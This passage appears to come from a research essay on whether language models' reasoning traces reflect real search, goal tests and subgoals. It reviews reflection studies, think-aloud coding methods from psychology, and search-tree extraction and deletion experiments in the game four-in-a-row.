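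More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning a correct answer stayed correct or a wrong one stayed the same. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A sound check leaves a correct answer unchanged, so if most first answers are right, most checks will change nothing, however carefully the model carries them out. These numbers therefore don't show that the checks have no effect. The share of wrong answers that the checks catch would be more informative. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is more suspicious, because we'd expect the opposite if they checked when an answer was likely to be wrong.

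Kang, Deng and colleagues also trained two smaller models on traces cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Training on the longest traces instead of the shortest improved accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and reflections after the first answer contributed only 0.3 points. Training on reflections evidently helped these models for some reason other than catching mistakes.

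However, the study has little bearing on verdicts such as "too big". In the invented trace, the first candidate answer would presumably be the one in line 10, so only lines 11 and 12 would count as reflection. The three rejections that might lead a reader to call the trace a search come before line 10.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports more favourable evidence about checks on intermediate steps. Where a model explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%). These figures cover only checks that led to a correction, so they don't show how many other checks had no effect.

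Checks that come after an answer look weaker. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, these checks mostly repeat the earlier reasoning and add little that could reveal a mistake. In 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, *Know When to Stop* (2026) finds more recalculation and self-contradiction in the incorrect traces, even among traces of similar length. The checking may do harm, or models may just recalculate more when they are stuck.

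These studies support the third premise, which requires only that verdicts can be idle, but not the stronger claim that they usually are. In Lee, Sun and colleagues' model, the verdict on an attempt determines whether another attempt follows.

### Whether models stop when they have a solution

Many traces continue well after reaching an answer. They would stop sooner if passing a goal test ended the reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five models by asking for a trial answer after each step, and found that 41% to 52% of the tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of this excess to models' failure to detect that they have reached a correct answer.

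A model that keeps reasoning after it reaches the right answer can also end up with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every step and forced the model to answer by adding a sentence in which it claims to have suddenly found the solution. They then compared the model's normal accuracy with its accuracy if someone who knew the answers had stopped it at the first correct one.

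| Model and problems | Normal accuracy | Stopped at first correct answer | Steps, normal | Steps, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |

The gap between the two accuracies is the share of problems on which the model could give the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. Part of it is probably luck. With more than a hundred forced answers per trace, and only four options per question on GPQA, a model whose answer keeps changing will often hit the right one by chance. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation. In their tests of models that also take images, models lost a correct answer more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11% of solved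 problems), although open questions are harder to guess correctly.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers can force an answer out of a model before the model has proposed one, let alone tested it. A solver with a working goal test would continue past that point because it would not yet have a candidate to test. The failing 24 Game traces in which ARBOR found a correct solution avoid this problem, because the solver had written down a solution that passes the task's test but didn't end with it.

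Caldarella and colleagues also tried a stopping rule without a goal test. A program ended the reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. When that number was two, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, and accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. The rule is a poor substitute for a goal test because an answer can be stable without being correct.

Reasoning past a solution shows that reaching a solution and stopping are separate events in these traces, so a reader can't conclude from a trace's ending that its last answer passed a test. It doesn't prove that the solver has no test, because a person who is unsure of a calculation on a hard problem may sensibly repeat it.

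### What an optimizer needs

For Hubinger and colleagues, an optimizer must search internally through possible outputs or plans and score them with an objective function explicitly represented within the system. It doesn't need a separate goal test. In one of their examples, the objective function is 1 if an agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise, so it also serves as a goal test.

Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs for the cap. Training a language model also searches through possible settings of the network for ones that earn a high reward, but the resulting model can earn that reward without representing any objective of its own.

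A reasoning trace is behaviour, and one can always find some objective that behaviour appears to serve. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and note that even a bottle cap arguably has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. A reader who infers a goal test from where a trace stops risks the same kind of empty description, because any answer the solver stopped at would then count as the one it was looking for.

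The trace is also part of the model's input, so we could count its text as part of the system. Lines 11 and 12 would then represent an objective very explicitly. But the objective must also determine what is selected. In the variant where the model writes "no" and then answers with the expression for 28, the trace contains an objective that doesn't determine the answer.

So a trace without a written test can't show whether the model is an optimizer in this sense, however many branches the trace has. The network may compare each attempt with the target without writing the result down. Even in a model that wrote its verdicts down, Lee, Sun and colleagues had to switch off parts of the network to find such a comparison.

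Traces can still give evidence that a model isn't pursuing a particular objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things behave identically there, and their behavior differs only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Similarly, a solver that stops when its expression equals 24 and one that stops when its text looks like a finished solution could write the same traces on most puzzles. They differ on a line like "Check: 15 + 13 = 24, correct", where the sum is actually 28 and only the second solver would stop. A single example could be a slip in arithmetic, but if a model regularly accepted wrong sums as long as they were written as a check, we would have good reason to doubt that it was testing for 24.

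## Whether the coded states and operators belong to the model

A solver can write "correct" without testing anything, and a text can describe a tree of attempts that nobody searched. For example, the language model that wrote Zeng and colleagues' artificial traces of the 24 puzzle was matching trees it already had, not looking for 24. Their extractor still recovered the shapes of those trees well. It is meant to find the tree that a text describes, not to determine whether a search produced the text.

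To claim that the states and operators belong to the model and not just to the text, an analyst needs more than a plausible tree. The evidence can meet three standards, each harder to satisfy than the one before:

- coders working separately find the same states and operators;
- the coding predicts what the model does next;
- changing a coded part of the trace changes the outcome as the coding implies.

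### Agreement between coders

Psychologists who code recordings of people thinking aloud check that the codes don't depend on who assigns them. In a practical guide to this work, van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994), in *The Think Aloud Method*, recommend using coders with no stake in the result. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Suppose they code 100 passages, both choose A for 99, and they disagree about the last. They agree 99% of the time, but kappa is 0, since chance alone would give the same agreement. If they instead both choose A for 50 and B for 49, they still agree 99% of the time, but kappa is 0.98. Van Someren and colleagues strongly advise improving the coding scheme when kappa is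 below 0.70.

Two coders could easily fall short of this on the invented trace. Suppose both mark the lines that apply an operator, but one tracks which numbers remain and marks seven lines (2 to 6, 9 and 10), while the other marks every line containing arithmetic, which adds lines 7 and 11. They agree on ten of the twelve lines, or 83%, but they would agree on 54% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.64. They could reach perfect agreement, a kappa of 1, by both marking every line with arithmetic, but they would then wrongly agree that the solver multiplied 6 by 4 in line 11, when only 24 was left.

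A reliable coding can also be useless for testing a prediction. Van Someren and colleagues warn that if coders need the surrounding text to assign a code, the analyst can't test the order of the steps, because that order helped determine the codes. For example, we placed line 9 in {6, 9, 13} because in lines 7 and 8 the solver set the goal of making a 4 to go with the 6. We therefore can't cite line 9 as evidence that this solver acts on its subgoals.

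### When spoken thoughts are evidence

Newell and Simon based their Problem Behavior Graph on the assumption that what people say while solving a problem reflects how they solve it. Many psychologists doubted this, but Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended it in *Verbal Reports as Data* with a theory of how people produce such reports. They argued that people can say what they are currently attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Saying it aloud shouldn't affect their thinking if it is already in words, and should mostly just slow them down if it isn't. But if an experimenter asks for something they weren't attending to, such as their reasons, they have to work it out, and this can change what they do.

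The experiments they review mostly fit this account. In one, people learned which feature distinguished pairs of letters. The 40 who thought aloud did about as well as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In another, people who had to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi found shorter solutions than people who didn't.

The most relevant comparison is Newell and Simon's, between seven people who thought aloud while working on two logic proofs and 64 people who had worked on the same proofs silently. Both groups explored essentially the same parts of the problem space about equally often, including in their unsuccessful attempts, so thinking aloud hadn't created the search tree. What people say can also predict what they do. In a card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

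The best-known case against verbal reports is a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people often can't report what influenced their behaviour. Ericsson and Simon reply that many of the reviewed experiments asked people to explain their behaviour some time afterwards, with questions they could answer plausibly without remembering anything. Some questions couldn't be answered from memory at all. For example, a person can't remember why she acted differently from people in another experimental group, because she never compared herself with them.

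Ericsson and Simon give verbal reports no "privileged status". A report is behaviour, and a theory has to explain it like any other. If an experimenter asks people whether they used subgoals, they can say yes without having used any. A report is much harder to explain away when someone names a particular subgoal without being asked and that subgoal fits the rest of the solution. Not mentioning a step is weaker evidence that the person didn't use it, because people often don't report steps that practice has made automatic.

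Some of this carries over to reasoning traces. A model writes its trace before its answer, nobody has to question it afterwards, and an analyst can compare the trace with the answer. Specific remarks are also better evidence than general ones. A model is more likely to write "let me try another approach" without changing anything than to write "13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10" without doing the subtraction.

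However, the theory that justifies trusting people's speech doesn't carry over to language models. Ericsson and Simon expected speech to reflect thought because people speak from the same short-term memory they use to solve the problem. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this shared memory, and training that rewards correct answers doesn't directly reward the model for describing what its network computes.

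The comparison with silent solvers doesn't apply to models either. A person who stops talking goes on thinking in much the same way, but a model's text is part of its input, so removing the text changes the process. A model is more like the people who solved the Tower of Hanoi better because they had to give reasons. The text can therefore affect the model's answer, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached it.

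### Programs that reproduce a protocol

Newell and Simon demanded more of a coding than agreement. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes their method in four steps:

1. Identify the solver's problem space from the concepts and actions in the transcript.
2. Translate the transcript into a path through that space.
3. Find what the states in which the solver used each operator have in common, and write rules that choose the same operators in those states.
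4. Turn the rules into a computer program, run it and compare its behaviour with the solver's.

The last step exposes gaps that a verbal explanation can hide. If the program stops halfway or takes a different path, the analyst has missed something.

VanLehn (1989) achieved an unusually close fit in *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*, which reanalyses a 90-minute recording of someone solving the five-disc Tower of Hanoi. He reported that his model explained 96% of the lines in the transcript, but his calculation counts moves and goals, not lines. The solver made 130 moves and mentioned 41 goals. The model explained 166 of these 171 items but also predicted two goal statements that she never made, so the fit was (166 − 2)/171, or 96%. By the same formula, Newell and Simon's analysis of a letters-for-digits puzzle scored 80%.

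The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because a few simple rules, such as not moving the same disc twice in a row, account for 95 of the 130 moves. VanLehn also wrote six of his ten rules to explain the remaining moves, so the figure measures how well the rules fit the recording he built them from. He calls the formula "quite ad hoc".

A program can also reproduce a person's behaviour using a different method. VanLehn notes that four programs could make some or all of this solver's strategy changes. One looked for patterns in its recent moves, another analysed its search tree, a third was a neural network, and a fourth learned by storing chunks of earlier problem solving. Their success couldn't show which of them, if any, worked the way she did.

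The four-step method fell out of use in the 1990s. Ohlsson, who had used it, estimates that each recording took 10 to 30 hours to analyse. He needed 46 pages to report on a four-minute recording. That report explained how one person had solved one problem, and people's strategies differed too much to average. He came to regard fitting programs to individual recordings as overfitting. Researchers now usually code the passages, count them and compare groups, which discards the order of the passages.

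Language models remove some of these obstacles. One model can code thousands of traces written by another, and researchers can fit one simple rule to all of a model's choices instead of writing a separate program for each session. Such a rule is less likely to fit the quirks of a single trace, but it can still predict the model's choices correctly without describing how the model makes them.

### Search trees from a board game

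In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues took this approach with the game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The states are board positions and the operators are legal moves, so there is little dispute about either. The researchers held a tournament among 27 language models and analysed 9,696 complete reasoning traces from 14 of them. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for the other 13.

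GPT-5 extracted a tree from each trace, with the model's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. The instructions allowed only moves that the trace explicitly named. This rule was meant to stop GPT-5 from adding its own steps, but it also excludes anything the model considered without naming it.

To check GPT-5's trees, a human annotator transcribed 140 traces, ten from each model. The average similarity was 0.956, and 75.0% of the trees were identical. The rest typically differed by a single node. GPT-5 found 97.3% of the annotator's nodes at depth 1 but only 83.7% at depth 4. It also added wrong nodes at about the same rate, so it didn't make the trees systematically too shallow. With only one annotator, the check doesn't show how well two people would agree.

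It also does not show what the extractor would find in text that contains no search. The closest evidence comes from a simple program that picked out every square a trace mentioned. It found an average of 18.1 squares per trace, while the annotator found 6.3 moves. Much of the difference arises because models also name squares to describe the board, as in "White has a piece at (1,3)." A coder who treated every named square as a possible move could find a large search tree in text that only describes the board.

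A fuller control would run the extractor on texts whose origin is known. A description of the board should produce no tree. A commentary by someone who knew in advance which move to recommend could produce a large tree, as could text from a program that named legal moves at random. Those trees would indicate how much of the structure comes from the way people write about games. A researcher could then check whether the trees from reasoning traces differ from them in any way relevant to the choice of move.

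### Which nodes predict the move

Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort, and it had larger trees and a higher win rate at the higher level. Chen, Li and colleagues take this as causal evidence that searching more improves play. But higher effort gives the model more tokens for all its reasoning, so the extra moves in the tree may not be the cause of the higher win rate.

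They also separated breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, from depth, the number of moves ahead it searched. When they used both to predict win rate, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth wasn't (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence that depth has no effect, because there were only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

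A more direct way to find out whether a model uses its deeper nodes is to predict its moves with and without them. The researchers did this with a function h(s) that scores a position by features such as two or three pieces in a row. They compared two rules for choosing a move:

- The full-tree rule scores the last position on each branch and works backward, assuming that each player chooses the option that is best for them.
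- The myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each first move and ignores everything deeper.

Each rule gives every first move i a value Vᵢ, which determines the probability that the model plays it:

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Suppose a trace contains moves A and B, with one reply to each. The position after A scores 5, but the reply reduces it to −3. The position after B scores 2, and the reply reduces it to 1. The myopic rule gives A a probability of about 95%, while the full-tree rule gives B a probability of about 98%. One move is weak evidence for either rule, but over many turns the rule that better describes the model's choices should give higher probability to the moves it played.

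The myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The researchers also tried a mixed rule, in which a number γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the deeper nodes. The best value of γ was near zero for every model.

As a control, they then tested the fitting procedure on choices they had simulated with each rule. For 12 of the 13 models, it identified the right rule whichever one had generated the choices. They also repeated the analysis with a more general scoring function. The myopic rule still fitted every model better, but γ was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them, so these models may have made some use of their deeper nodes.

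A third comparison is less convincing. The myopic rule also did better than a rule that scored every legal move without using the tree, which Chen, Li and colleagues take to show that the trees carry information about the choice. But the researchers gave GPT-5 the model's final answer when it extracted the tree, instructed it to include the chosen move, and excluded turns on which that move was missing from the tree. The myopic rule therefore chose from a short list that always contained the model's move. This doesn't affect its comparison with the full-tree rule, which used the same list.

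The myopic rule can favour a move that blocks a threat even if the trace never mentions the opponent's next move, because its scoring function counts the opponent's unfinished rows. The network could also look ahead without writing anything down. The result shows only that the deeper nodes in the text do little to predict the choice.

An earlier study of people playing this game found the opposite: a rule using a search tree predicted their moves better than a myopic one. It estimated that people searched four to six moves deep, while the language models' average maximum depth was 1.78. Chen, Li and colleagues caution that the people's trees and the language models' trees were obtained differently. Nobody can observe a person's search tree, so the earlier study inferred the trees by fitting a model to the moves. A person might also say aloud only part of a tree inferred this way, so the difference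 in method could partly explain the difference in depth.

### Deleting parts of the trace

A coding can predict a model's moves even if the text has no influence on them, because the model could choose a move from the board alone and then write a tree to justify it. Chen, Li and colleagues tested for this using traces from three models. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled each paragraph with the first move it discussed and the depth of every move it named. The researchers then deleted passages from the traces, gave the models the shortened traces and made them answer almost immediately.

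| Text missing from the trace | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and largest rejected branch | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Final decision and chosen branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, with paragraphs naming only first moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs naming only replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

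Every condition removed the final decision, because otherwise the model could copy it. Deleting a rejected branch almost never changed the answer, so a gap in the text is rarely enough to change it. Deleting the chosen branch had a much larger effect, so the text about that move must have influenced the choice. Restoring the shallow paragraphs removed most of the effect, and restoring the replies as well lowered the rate of changed answers by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

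The text of the chosen branch wasn't the only influence on the move, since the models still played the same move without it on 39.8% to 68.0% of turns. They could still see the board and the opening part of the trace, where they often look for threats before considering any particular move.

The last row of the table is also a limited test of deeper passages, because it restores paragraphs that name only the opponent's replies, not those that look further ahead or combine several depths. Even so, the results count against the idea that the models needed the deeper passages when they answered. With only the shallow paragraphs restored and all the deeper ones in that branch missing, the models still kept their move on more than 95% of turns.

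But the deeper passages may have influenced the shallow ones before being deleted. Suppose a model looks three moves ahead, finds that (2,4) wins, and then writes, "So (2,4) looks strong." That conclusion names only a first move, so it counts as shallow and goes back into the trace. The model can then choose (2,4) from the conclusion alone, even if it would never have written that conclusion without looking ahead. The experiment shows that the deeper text adds little once the model has the shallow text, but the deeper text may still have helped produce the shallow text.

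The small effect of deleting a rejected branch doesn't show whether the model compared its options either. A solver that picks the best of several moves will pick the same one if a worse move is deleted, and so will a solver that writes out the rejected moves without using them to choose. To distinguish them, we could rewrite the rejected branch so that it leads to a forced win. A solver that compares the branches should then switch to that move, at least if it treats the rewritten text as correct.

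To measure the whole effect of a passage, we would have to change it and have the model regenerate everything after it. For example, in line 7 of the invented trace, the solver writes that 24 is 6 × 4, which sets up the goal of making a 4. We could replace this sentence with "24 is 6 + 18" and generate many continuations. If line 7 works as an operator that sets a subgoal, the solver should now try to make 18 from 9 and 13. If it still makes a 4 just as often as before, the subgoal belongs to our coding and not to the solver.

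We would also need continuations from a reworded version of the original line, such as "6 × 4 makes 24", since any edit might have some effect. Ideally, the replacement would come from the model's own alternative continuations after line 6. A model may try to correct a sentence it would never have written, and its continuation would then show little about how it uses its own subgoals.
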